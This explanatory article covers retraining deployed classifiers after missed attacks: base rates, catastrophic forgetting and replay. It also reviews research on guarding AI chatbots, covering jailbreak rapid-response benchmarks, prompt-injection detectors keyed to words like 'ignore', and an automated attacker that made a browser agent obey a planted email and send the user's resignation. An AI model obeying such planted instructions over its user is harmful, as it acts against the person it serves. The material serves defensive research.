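# Retraining a Deployed Classifier After an Attack It Missed

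## What does it mean to retrain a classifier after a missed attack?

Retraining after a missed attack means taking a detection model already in use, training it on examples of an attack it failed to flag, and redeploying it. Companies do this with models that screen email for phishing, files for malware, networks for intruders and payments for fraud. AI developers do it with models that monitor what people ask a chatbot and how it replies. Attackers change their methods, so a detector that nobody updates tends to catch less over time. But training on one attack also changes the scores the model gives other inputs, including harmless ones, which causes many of the difficulties with retraining.

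### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A classifier gives each input a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The score depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An operator can move the threshold without changing the weights. When an input is flagged, a mail filter may remove the message from the inbox, while an AI company may refuse the request or hand it to a less capable model.

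A missed event, or false negative, is a hostile input the classifier did not flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless input it did flag. The number of each depends on the base rate, the share of incoming inputs that are hostile, which is usually tiny in security work.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are hostile, a base rate of one in 10,000. Its classifier catches 80 of the 100 and falsely flags 0.1% of the harmless requests. After the classifier misses a serious attack, the operator retrains it, and the new version catches 95 of the 100 but falsely flags 0.3% of the harmless requests.

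| Per day | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests caught | 80 | 95 |
| Missed events | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| All flags | about 1,080 | about 3,095 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 7% | about 3% |

The last row is an application of Bayes' theorem. Let b be the base rate, d the share of hostile inputs that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Then:

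share of flags that are right = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

The share of flagged requests that are attacks is 0.00008 / (0.00008 + 0.0009999), or 7.4%, for the old version and 3.1% for the retrained one. The retrained version misses three-quarters fewer attacks, but a request it flags is less than half as likely to be one. It catches 15 more attacks and raises 2,000 more false alarms, about 133 for each additional catch. If an analyst spends ten minutes on every flag, that adds about 336 hours of work a day. Overall accuracy is no guide here, since a classifier that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99% of these requests correctly, more than either version.

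Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) works through the same problem for a small computer network. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate had to fall to 0.001%. The detection rate mattered much less, since at that false-alarm rate 58% of alarms would still be real if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions, but the conclusion holds wherever attacks are this rare.

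False-alarm rates of a few tenths of a percent occur in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a 0.38% increase in refusals from one set of guards on the company's chatbot. The trade-off in the example is realistic too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a classifier that the company retrained to block one reported bypass also flagged more harmless coding requests.

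### Four ways to respond to a miss

Moving the threshold is the quickest response. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, and the scores from the existing weights determine how many false alarms come with each catch rate. In the running example, suppose that lowering the old version's threshold enough to catch 95 attacks would falsely flag 1% of harmless requests, or about 10,000 a day. The retrained version catches the same 95 while falsely flagging 3,000 a day. The reason to retrain is that it can improve how well the scores separate hostile requests from harmless ones, which no change of threshold can do.

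An operator can also leave the classifier unchanged and add a separate fixed rule, such as a block on one sender's domain or one known file. If all 20 missed requests contain the same odd string, a rule against that string stops them all with almost no false alarms, but it fails once the attacker drops the string. Kamdar, Moore and Schmid (2026), in *How Abnormal Taught AI Agents To Write Detectors*, describe this failure in automatically written mail detectors, which tend to match a domain or a subject line and miss the next variant. A broader rule helps catch variants, but Axelsson pointed out that a more general pattern also has more chances to fire on harmless activity.

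Fine-tuning continues training the existing model's weights on a small new data set, which is fast. Full retraining trains a new model from scratch on the old and new data together. This takes longer, but it lets engineers change the model's design or the features it uses.

Some methods fall between these. *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019) compares two ways of updating a malware classifier at the security company FireEye, using a public collection of 1.1 million Windows program files from 2017. Krisiloff trained a model of 1,000 decision trees on the files from January to August, ran it on those from September and October, and added the files it misclassified to the training data. One update built a new model of 1,100 trees from scratch. The other kept the original 1,000 trees and trained 100 more on top. On the files from November and December, the original model was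 right 99.10% of the time, the fully retrained one 99.33% and the extended one 99.34%. The extended model also corrected 84% of the mistakes added to the training data. Building on the old model therefore did not reduce accuracy here, but Krisiloff trained the extra trees on both the old and new data, whereas plain fine-tuning would leave out the old data.

### An update from start to finish

A classifier doesn't flag the attacks it misses, so its developers have to learn of them some other way. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists three channels for the safeguards on its Claude models: slower, more accurate monitors that check conversations afterwards, rewards for outside researchers who report a bypass, and firms that watch public forums and black markets. Developers can't retrain on a miss that no channel picks up, so the known misses may be a poor sample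 of all misses.

Engineers then gather the inputs, their scores, and whatever came before and after. Moore (2022), in *Building a System to Automatically Retrain and Launch Models*, an account from the email-security company Abnormal, mentions attackers who send several innocuous emails before the one with the phishing link. If the logs keep only the last email, the team can't study how the attackers led up to it.

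Next, somebody labels each input as hostile or harmless. The right label is not always obvious, as with the emails in Moore's example, which have harmless text but a harmful purpose. A wrong label, whether made by mistake or arranged by the attacker, will push the weights in the wrong direction.

Once the team has labels, it assembles the training data, choosing how far back to go, what to filter out and how many new examples to mix with the old. When new examples are scarce, Anthropic has a language model write large numbers of variants of the observed attack. If the team trains on the new examples alone, the classifier may become much worse at what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

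Then training changes the weights. The simplest kind of classifier, logistic regression, shows what this does. Each feature of an input, such as a word, has one weight; the classifier adds up the weights of the features present and converts the sum into a score p between 0 and 1. One training step changes each weight by

η · (y − p) · x

where y is the label (1 for hostile, 0 for harmless), x is 1 if the input has that feature and 0 if it does not, and η is a small step size. A missed attack with a score of 0.2 and a label of 1 therefore raises the weight of every feature it contains by 0.8η. For a harmless request that shares three of those features, the sum goes up by 2.4η. Neural networks are far less tidy, but they too apply one set of weights to every input, and harmless requests that resemble the attack can cross the threshold along with it.

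Before release, the team compares the new version with the old one on recent data held out of training. Abnormal also runs the candidate together with its other detectors, because a model that does well alone can still make the whole system worse if the others already catch the same attacks and it adds only false alarms. A model that is more accurate overall can also make new mistakes. Krisiloff's fully retrained model was more accurate than the original but misclassified 246 files that the original had classified correctly.

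Releasing a retrained classifier can cause problems because other systems depend on its scores. Krisiloff imagines a web filter that raises an alert when an address scores above 0.9, or above 0.5 if it is also on a blocklist. If retraining raises the scores of all .com addresses, both cut-offs will be in the wrong place. Sift's *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* describes a similar problem at the fraud-detection company, where many customers act on the riskiest scores, so even a better model could disrupt their operations. Changes to the surrounding code can also cause failures. Abnormal Security gives the example of an engineer who changes how the system computes a feature without retraining the model that uses it. The detector may then miss a damaging attack.

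### Online and offline updates

All of this assumes an offline update, in which engineers train and test a separate model and replace the live one only if the tests go well. An online update changes the live model's weights as new labelled data arrive, with little or no human review.

Most published accounts of deployed security classifiers describe offline updates, but there are few accounts and most come from the companies themselves, so they don't show how common each practice is. Moore describes offline tests, then a trial on live traffic in which the new model records its decisions without acting on them, then a period in which it acts on live mail. The wider team then reviews the figures, chiefly new attacks caught and new false alarms, and either promotes the model to production or has it turned off. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an offline update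 meant to reduce false alarms. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still flagged harmful requests before releasing it.

Offline retraining can run without a person reviewing each version. Abnormal automated much of its process, and Moore's sample configuration retrains a spam model every week on two weeks of logs. The new version has to outperform the old one on the most recent week of data, and on live traffic it has to catch more attacks without raising more false alarms. People use their judgement to write those conditions, but may not be involved again for months.

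The mail filter Apache SpamAssassin is an example of online updating. While scanning, it automatically trains its learning component on high-scoring mail as spam and low-scoring mail as legitimate, according to the documentation for *Mail::SpamAssassin::Plugin::AutoLearnThreshold*. It ignores the learning component's own verdict when it picks these examples, which limits the risk of the component training on its own errors. However, a hostile message that scores low on the remaining tests enters the training data as legitimate mail, which can make another miss more likely.

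*Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses "continual learning" for any arrangement in which data collected in operation affect a model's behaviour, so Abnormal's weekly retraining counts too. The agency says frequent change helps against new threats and gives attackers a changing target, but warns that it lets possibly untrusted people influence the model. It advises treating a retrained model as a new model, testing it accordingly, and keeping a way to restore the previous one. That advice seems right for both kinds of update, though it is much harder to follow when the weights change with every batch of mail.

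### Why data from an attack are different

Ordinary training works best when the examples resemble the inputs the classifier will receive later. Data from a hostile episode, the period in which an adversary attacked the system, resemble those inputs poorly.

The team has very few examples of the missed attack. In the running example, the old version misses 20 attack requests a day, while 999,900 harmless ones arrive, and the team may have found only a handful of the 20. The team also has to work fast. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a bypass, depending on severity. Abnormal reports adding one attack to its language models within hours, after other mail filters had let through messages that threatened people with violence if they did not vote for Donald Trump. A labeller with a few hours and a few examples has little chance to get second opinions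 or find the harmless messages that look most like the attack.

The examples also tend to resemble one another. If one person sent all 20 requests from the same template, they carry little more information than a single request, and a classifier can fit them perfectly by learning an incidental detail of the template, such as a greeting or a file name. Machine-written variants add more examples and some variety, but they all derive from the same few originals.

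An attacker chose the recorded examples. Harmless users do not usually pick their words to get a particular score, but an attacker may try many versions and keep the one that passes. The recorded examples are therefore the inputs that worked against the old classifier. Once the new version starts to block them, the attacker has a reason to send something else.

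## Does the retrained classifier catch the next attack of the same kind?

A retrained classifier usually catches the next attack if it closely resembles the recorded one. In published tests on classifiers that guard AI chatbots, retraining on a few examples stopped nearly all further attacks of the same kind and most variations on them. But those tests didn't include attacks written against the retrained version, and a real attacker can try that version and adjust. Retraining on a few examples can also make a classifier flag harmless inputs that share words with the attack.

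### Learning too little or too much

A classifier retrained on a handful of examples can learn something too narrow, such as a file name that the next attack may not contain. In the same update, it can also learn something too broad, such as a word common in attacks, and start to flag harmless inputs that contain it.

Take a logistic regression classifier with a threshold of 0.5 that missed an attack scoring 0.2. The attack contains four words whose weights were close to zero. Two of them belong to the attack's method, and the other two, a greeting and a file name, are incidental. Each training step raises all four weights equally, whatever the words mean. If training changes only these weights and continues until the attack scores 0.9, each weight rises by about 0.9, with these results:

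| Input | How many of the four words it contains | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded attack | 4 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| A variant without the greeting and file name | 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A variant that also rewords part of the method | 1 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| A harmless request with similar wording | 3 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

The retrained classifier catches the recorded attack and a close variant. It still misses a more heavily reworded version, and it now flags a harmless request that it used to let through.

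Harmless training examples can correct this. Over one pass through the training data, the weight of a word changes by roughly

η · (A − H)

where A is the sum of 1 − p over the attacks that contain the word, and H is the sum of p over the harmless examples that contain it. A word that appears in the attacks and in no harmless example can only gain weight. If the team adds 50 harmless messages with the same greeting, H grows whenever the classifier scores those messages too high, and the greeting loses weight again.

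Neural networks make the narrow error too. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which proposes a guard that keeps updating as new attacks appear, tested the guard model LlamaGuard-8B on 100 unsafe requests similar to its training data, then on 300 disguised versions made by applying three known attack methods separately to each request. It concluded that current guards have trouble with attacks that keep changing.

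### Training on one example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports a much fuller test, using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Its benchmark, RapidResponseBench, measures how well a defence blocks further jailbreaks after its operator has seen a few that worked.

The researchers ran six known jailbreak strategies against three chatbots of the time: GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. A separate classifier, Llama-Guard-2-8B, screened each prompt before the chatbot received it. For each strategy, they built three sets of attacks: one for the defence to learn from, one to test it on the same form of the strategy, and one to test it on a changed form. Each set covered 100 harmful goals, and no goal appeared in more than one set, so a classifier could not do well by memorising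 topics. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked.

One example is very little to train on, so the researchers had a language model summarise how the example worked and then write new prompts that used the same approach for different harmful goals. They generated 1,000 of these variants per strategy and gave them, along with the observed attacks and harmless queries, to five kinds of defence.

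| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains Llama Guard further on the attacks and harmless queries | Best on both test sets |
| Text-matching rules | Has a language model write patterns and blocks any prompt that fits one | Strong on the same form, much weaker on the changed form |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a logistic regression on numerical summaries of the prompts | Also much weaker on the changed form |
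| Few-shot guard | Shows Llama Guard the five most similar known attacks alongside each prompt | Lost less on the changed form |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder of the chatbot's principles to the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on the changed form |

Fine-tuning the guard after one example of each attack strategy cut the success rate of same-form attacks by 99.6% and of changed-form attacks by 93.6%, averaged over the three chatbots. The text-matching rules also cut the success rate of same-form attacks more than fifteenfold after one example. But they were weak against changed-form attacks, a weakness Abnormal's engineers also saw in automatically written mail detectors.

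The synthetic variants account for much of the gain. Across both test sets, 12% of attacks got past the guard fine-tuned without variants, compared with about 1.3% for the guard trained with the full number of variants. Both training sets were the same size, because the one without variants repeated the observed examples, so the improvement came from variety rather than quantity. The arithmetic above suggests that when 1,000 prompts share a method but differ in goal and wording, the features of the method gain weight on all of them, while an incidental phrase gains weight on only a few. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40%, but the rate did not fall steadily across the models in between.

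Some variants were faulty. In one, the writing model was supposed to write a dangerous request but wrote one for instructions on building a device that warns a community of an emergency. The request was harmless, though the text around it still looked like a jailbreak. Labelling such a prompt as hostile trains the guard to rely on the surrounding text instead of the request, which is the broad error again.

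### Where the experiment was easier than real life

All five defences increased refusals of harmless queries. The increase was small for the fine-tuned guard because the researchers reset its threshold after training to keep the system's overall refusal rate the same as before. However, they chose the threshold using the training data. Classifiers tend to do better on queries they have trained on than on new ones, so a threshold that gives the right refusal rate in training can give a higher one in use.

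The harmless queries also came from a single collection, WildChat, a set of messages people sent to ChatGPT. Llama Guard had probably not trained on WildChat before, and Peng and colleagues say that its good result may come partly from adapting to that collection. Automatic filters had removed inappropriate messages from WildChat, probably including some of the harmless ones that look most like attacks. A bank or a biology department therefore can't assume that refusals would rise as little among its own users. When attacks are rare, even a small rise can add refusals of harmless queries that far outnumber the additional attacks caught.

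Peng and colleagues also assume that the operator finds out which attacks succeeded, because a slower check can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it. In practice, that check will miss some successful attacks too.

The main limitation is that the researchers fixed the changed forms in advance, so none came from an attacker who had tried the retrained guard, seen what it blocked and looked for a way around it. They acknowledge that people who know how the update works may be able to design attacks that exploit it. The 93.6% figure is good evidence that the guard learned more than the exact wording of its examples, but weak evidence about how long it would keep blocking a persistent attacker.

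### Attack and retraining at AI companies

Anthropic has since built the method into its plans. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), engineers can often fix a bypass in 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers. When an attack exposes a more fundamental weakness, the company may spend weeks or months developing new kinds of defence. It chooses between these responses based on how widely known the bypass is, how well it works, what the response would cost and how much it would disrupt legitimate users.

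The company also tested the method on attacks by people. It took about 16,000 prompts from past exercises in which outsiders tried to break its classifiers, and split them into halves by date. It then trained a classifier on synthetic variants of the earlier half. The new classifier reduced the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days.

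This test is more realistic than one with prearranged variants, because people changed their attacks over time for their own reasons. The result shows that retraining would have stopped most of the later attacks, but the attackers were still facing the old classifier and might have tried something else if their usual methods had stopped working. If the same people contributed to both halves, they may also have reused their own ideas.

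The retrained classifier also had a higher false alarm rate on GPQA-bio, a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks the classifier had started to block general biology more often, and that training it on harmless advanced biology would probably reduce the false alarms.

A developer can test a defence by building an attacker that adapts to it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an attacker for the company's browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks on things for its user. In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in a page or an email so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success, to teach a language model to write these attacks. Before finalising an attack, the model can try it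 on a simulated copy of the agent, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise it.

OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently fool it, releases the improved version and continues the search. In one attack the model found, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

This cycle retrains the agent itself rather than a separate classifier, but it lets the attacker respond to each update, which addresses the main gap in the tests by Anthropic and by Peng and colleagues. OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after an update, so outsiders can't tell how much a round of training helps. The company says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

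Google has similarly fine-tuned its Gemini models on a large set of automatically generated prompt injections, according to company researchers quoted by IT Brief New Zealand. The publication reports that attacks succeeded less often afterwards, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Google's paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), cautions that tests with a fixed set of attacks can be misleading, and that training on known attacks helps but can't cover every attack. The same caution applies to both the 93.6% and the 0.53% figures.

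### Harmless text with suspicious words

Classifiers that look for prompt injection are especially prone to the broad error, because many attacks use the same few words, such as "ignore". *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks whether it is all right to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAIv2, one of the best open-source detectors at the time, labelled this question an attack.

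To measure the problem, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject. They collected words that appear much more often in attacks than in harmless text, then had a language model and three people with security expertise remove irrelevant ones, which left 113 trigger words. A language model wrote 339 harmless texts using these words, a third with one, a third with two and a third with three, and people checked that none contained an attack. The table gives the share of inputs that each of several detectors classified correctly.

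| Detector | Harmless texts with trigger words | Other harmless texts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every attack but also flagged all but 3 of the 339 harmless texts with trigger words. Trigger words only partly explain these errors, since it also flagged nearly three-quarters of the other harmless texts. Their effect is clearer in ProtectAIv2, which correctly classified 86% of ordinary harmless texts but only 57% of those with trigger words. The detectors that rarely flagged harmless texts missed about half of the attacks or more, though one of them, Llama Guard 3, screens for harmful content in general rather than for prompt injection.

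Li and Liu did something close to retraining after a miss while developing their own detector. Their first version did poorly on some formats that attackers use, such as spreadsheets and log files, so they added 435 machine-written attacks in 17 formats to a training set of more than 76,000 texts. Detection of attacks rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, and accuracy on ordinary harmless text rose from 78.5% to 81.4%. But accuracy on NotInject fell from 75.2% to 64.3%, as 37 more of its 339 harmless texts set off false alarms. Tests on only attacks and ordinary text would have missed this drop.

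Li and Liu compared two remedies. One was a general technique that discourages a model from relying on shortcuts. It raised accuracy on NotInject to 86.7% but cut detection of attacks to 65.5%. Trigger words are real evidence of an attack, so a classifier that gives them too little weight will miss more attacks.

Their own remedy was to add the missing harmless examples to the training data. They ran every entry in the model's vocabulary through the classifier by itself and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts using those words. Fine-tuning the existing classifier on the expanded data raised accuracy on NotInject only to 68.1%, while training a new one from scratch raised it to 87.3% and detection of attacks to 77.4%. In this case at least, removing most of the bad association took full retraining rather than a quick fine-tuning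 run.

The gain may overstate how well the remedy works, because Li and Liu used the same language model, with the same instructions, to write both the test texts and the corrective ones. The classifier may have learned what that model's harmless sentences look like. An operator could do better by using real messages from its own users.

Newer guard models make far fewer of these mistakes, at least when they screen for harmful content rather than prompt injection. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested several on NotInject, and false alarms still became more common as the number of trigger words rose from one to three. The rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6% for IBM's Granite Guardian, from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and from 0% to 2.7% for Llama Guard 4. There were 113 texts at each level, so the last two increases are only four and three texts. Lek and colleagues were also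 comparing these guards with their own model.

They attribute the problem to what guards learn from. Training rewards a guard only for giving the right verdict, so it can rely on any words that happen to separate hostile from harmless examples. In one of their illustrations, moving the phrase "credit card details" to another place in a request could reverse a guard's verdict. Their alternative asks which label better explains the entire text:

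score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

Lek and colleagues' model estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and flags it when a score based on the two estimates is above zero. Every word contributes to both estimates, so one alarming phrase should matter less. They report fewer false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming wording. But this approach needs a different kind of model, so it's little help to an operator who must update an existing classifier this week.

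### Misses that more training cannot repair

Sometimes a classifier misses an attack because it never received the information it needed. For example, a classifier may read a chatbot's replies but not the users' requests. A reply that looks like ordinary advice may be harmful only because of what the user asked. If the same reply also occurs in harmless conversations, the classifier gets identical input and has to give both replies the same score.

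If one in every 100 occurrences of the reply belongs to an attack, training on a representative sample will bring the reply's score to about 0.01. No threshold can then flag the attack without also flagging the 99 harmless conversations. Retraining on the attack alone would raise the score enough to catch the attack, but it would also cause 99 false alarms for each attack caught.

Anthropic had this problem with an earlier system in which one classifier read the request and another read only the reply. Attackers made each part look harmless when read separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the solution, a single classifier that reads the reply together with the request while the chatbot is still writing. This needed no special training, because the existing request classifier worked well when given both.

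Testers the company invited to attack the new system found fewer than half as many serious bypasses per attempt as were found in the old one. The new system also refused a smaller share of ordinary traffic, but it cost about 50% more to run. The comparison is imperfect because testers found only two serious bypasses of the new system, and because the two systems also differed in classifier size and in the chatbot they guarded. Still, a drop in both bypasses and refusals is what one would expect if the old classifiers had lacked information.

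A classifier can lack context in other ways. A mail filter that scores each message separately can't detect the multi-email attacks that Moore describes, however many examples it trains on. The guard in the experiment by Peng and colleagues could process only about 8,000 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, and their software cut the middle out of any longer prompt before scoring it.

Before gathering more examples, engineers can check for missing context by showing a person exactly what the classifier received and asking whether the input is hostile. If the person can't tell either, the classifier needs to see more of the exchange, and training it further on the same inputs will mostly add false alarms.

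## What does the classifier forget while it learns the missed attack?

A classifier trained only on a missed attack is prone to catastrophic forgetting, which means it can stop catching older attacks and start flagging harmless inputs it used to let through. In published comparisons, the most reliable remedy short of full retraining is replay, which mixes stored older examples into the new training data. Methods that store no old examples did much worse. But replay only works if the stored examples are correctly labeled. In one experiment, flipping their labels destroyed nearly everything the detector had learned.

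### How learning one attack undoes another

Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's scores are. For a hostile example with score p, the loss is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A training step on a new example moves the weights the opposite way:

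new weights = old weights − η · g_new

Here g_new is the gradient for the new example and η is the step size. The same step also changes the loss on an old example, whose gradient is g_old. For a small step:

change in the old loss ≈ −η · (g_old · g_new)

The dot product g_old · g_new multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step improves the classifier on both examples. If it is negative, the gradients point in opposing directions, so the step that improves the classifier on the new example makes it worse on the old one.

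In logistic regression the gradient is (p − y) · x, so the dot product is:

g_old · g_new = (p_old − y_old) · (p_new − y_new) · (x_old · x_new)

Two attacks both have label 1, so the first two factors are negative and their product is positive. The sign of the whole expression therefore depends on the features. Two attacks conflict when features that are high in one are low in the other. An attack and a harmless input conflict when their features are similar, which explains the false alarms on trigger words.

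Suppose a network detector measures how many ports a connection tries and how much data it sends. Each value is relative to normal, so 1 means well above normal and −1 means well below. The weights are 1 and −1, and the threshold for the score is 0.5. An old attack, A, is a slow scan that tries many ports and sends little data. Its features are (1, −1), which give a weighted sum of 2 and a score of 0.88. The missed attack, B, sends a flood of data through the usual ports. Its features are (0, 1), which give a weighted sum of −1 and a score of 0.27.

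The table shows four training steps with a step size of 1, first with B alone and then with A included in every step.

| Steps | Score of B, training on B alone | Score of A, training on B alone | Score of B, training on both | Score of A, training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
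| 4 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Training on B alone changes only the second weight, which rises from −1 to 1.05. The detector now treats a high volume of data as suspicious instead of a low one, so it misses the slow scan. The formula predicts that the first step raises the loss on A by 0.09. The actual rise is 0.12, because a step size of 1 is too large for the approximation to be exact.

When every step includes A, training corrects for the drop in A's score. The weight on the number of ports rises from 1 to 1.75, and the detector catches both attacks. Training on B alone and stopping after two steps would also have left both attacks above the threshold. But a real detector has thousands of old examples at different distances from the threshold, and its developers can't tell when to stop unless they test the detector on those examples.

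A neural network has many more weights and therefore more ways to fit both attacks, but training on the new attack alone doesn't favour those solutions. Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Adaptation of DNN Classifiers using Elastic Weight Consolidation*, point out that this is why developers shuffle all kinds of examples together in initial training. If a network is trained on one kind after another, each round favours the latest kind.

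Classifiers that identify the type of attack are especially prone to forgetting. They have one output for each type, and the outputs are probabilities that must add up to 1. Each training step on a new type of attack lowers the outputs for all the others. If the update includes no examples of the older types, no training step raises their outputs again.

### What detectors forget in practice

*Catastrophic Forgetting*, a two-part account published in 2021 by the security company Sophos, describes the problem in a model that scores files for malware. Sophos took a model trained on files up to March 2019 and fine-tuned it each month until July on only that month's files. For comparison, it trained another model from scratch on all files from November 2018 to July 2019. With each update, the fine-tuned model got better at newer files and worse at older ones. The model trained from scratch was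 accurate on both. Sophos published these results as charts, without exact figures.

Sophos wanted fine-tuning to work because full retraining was slow and expensive. One run could take days or weeks. The company estimated that retraining 20 models every week, at $2,000 each, would cost about $2 million a year in computing alone.

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer neural network to detect network intrusions. They used CICIDS2017, a public collection of labelled network traffic. After cleaning, it contained about 1.14 million connections, of which 77% were harmless and the rest were attacks of seven types. The detector learned the traffic in four stages, with one or two new types of attack in each. They then tested it on harmless traffic and all seven types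 of attack.

In one version of the experiment, harmless traffic appeared only in the first stage. Updating the detector on new data alone left it with an accuracy of 0.52%, which is the share of the test data made up by the two attack types from the last stage. The detector had apparently forgotten everything else, including harmless traffic.

A live network always carries harmless traffic, so Ariffin and colleagues also ran a version that included it in every stage. Accuracy after the last stage rose to 77.1%, but harmless traffic and the last two attack types together make up 77.1% of the test data. A detector that classified all of that traffic correctly and missed every example of the five earlier attacks would get the same accuracy.

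The loss is easier to see in the macro-F1 score, which weights every class of traffic equally, however rare. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a class scores well only if the detector finds most of its examples and rarely assigns other traffic to it. The updated detector scored 0.35, while one trained on all the data at once scored 0.98.

Forgetting an attack becomes a problem when somebody uses it again. Knapińska and Furdek (2026) studied this in *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*, using attacks on optical fibre networks, such as jamming a signal or squeezing a fibre to disturb the light. Their data came from a laboratory network under six attacks (three methods at two strengths each). The detector was a small neural network that only had to distinguish attacks from normal operation.

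The researchers presented one attack at a time, each for 200 batches of 100 readings, and then repeated the sequence. They tested the detector on each batch before training it on that batch, and averaged the results over 100 random orders. Accuracy dropped each time the attack changed, even when it changed to one the detector had already learned. Reversing the order in the second round made almost no difference, so how long an attack had been absent didn't seem to matter.

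They also tested a detector they never updated. It still recognised the attack it was first trained on when that attack returned, but it couldn't adapt to the others. An attacker who suspects a defender trains mainly on recent attacks therefore has a reason to try an old one.

### Replay

To use replay, a team keeps a sample of labelled inputs from earlier training, both hostile and harmless. When a new attack turns up, the team trains on a shuffled mix of the stored inputs and the new ones, then adds some examples of the new attack to the store. If a training step on the new attack raises the loss on an old example, that example's gradient grows and pulls the weights back, as A's did in the worked example.

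Ariffin and colleagues compared replay with three other methods on the same transformer. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for old data. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the new model to match the old model's outputs. iCaRL stores some examples of each class, averages the network's internal representations of them, and assigns each new input to the class with the nearest average. The table shows results after the final stage.

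| Method | Accuracy, harmless traffic in first stage only | Accuracy, harmless traffic in every stage | Macro-F1, harmless traffic in every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data alone | 0.52% | 77.07% | 0.354 |
| EWC | 3.24% | 77.02% | 0.349 |
| LwF | 6.99% | 78.27% | 0.583 |
| iCaRL, 2,000 stored examples | 87.70% | 94.69% | 0.724 |
| Replay, 1% of old data stored | 99.49% | 99.80% | 0.964 |
| Replay, 10% of old data stored | 99.94% | 99.89% | 0.996 |
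| Training on everything at once | 99.97% | 99.55% | 0.980 |

Storing 1% of the old data was enough to recover almost all of the lost accuracy. That 1% included about 5,200 connections of harmless traffic but only about 33 from one of the rarer attacks.

Small differences in this table mean little, because Ariffin and colleagues ran each method with a single random seed. Training on everything at once gave 99.97% in one condition and 99.55% in the other. The paper recommends replay balanced across classes, but sampling each class in proportion to its frequency did about as well, and had a higher macro-F1 at the two smaller store sizes when harmless traffic was always present. The comparison with iCaRL is uneven, because even the 1% replay store held more than three times as many examples as iCaRL's. The gap between replay and the methods that store nothing is far too large for these problems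 to explain, and it also appeared in three other neural networks. With harmless traffic in the first stage only, replay reached about 95% to 97% accuracy in all three, and every method without stored examples stayed below 27%.

Sophos found that the amount of training data matters as well as the mix of old and new files. It first kept each pass through the data at 4 million files and replaced half of the new files with old ones. The model forgot less, but it still forgot something, and it also became less accurate on later files. Sophos then kept all the new files and added an equal number of old ones, which doubled the training data. The result was about as good as full retraining. Training took twice as long as plain fine-tuning, whereas full retraining took perhaps ten times as long or more.

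Knapińska and Furdek instead used replay when accuracy dropped. Their system collects 100 readings and checks how many the detector classified correctly. If accuracy is below 90%, it replaces harmless readings with stored attacks until attacks make up half of the batch. If the 100 readings include 13 attacks, for example, it replaces 37 harmless ones. They suggest choosing stored attacks that resemble the current readings.

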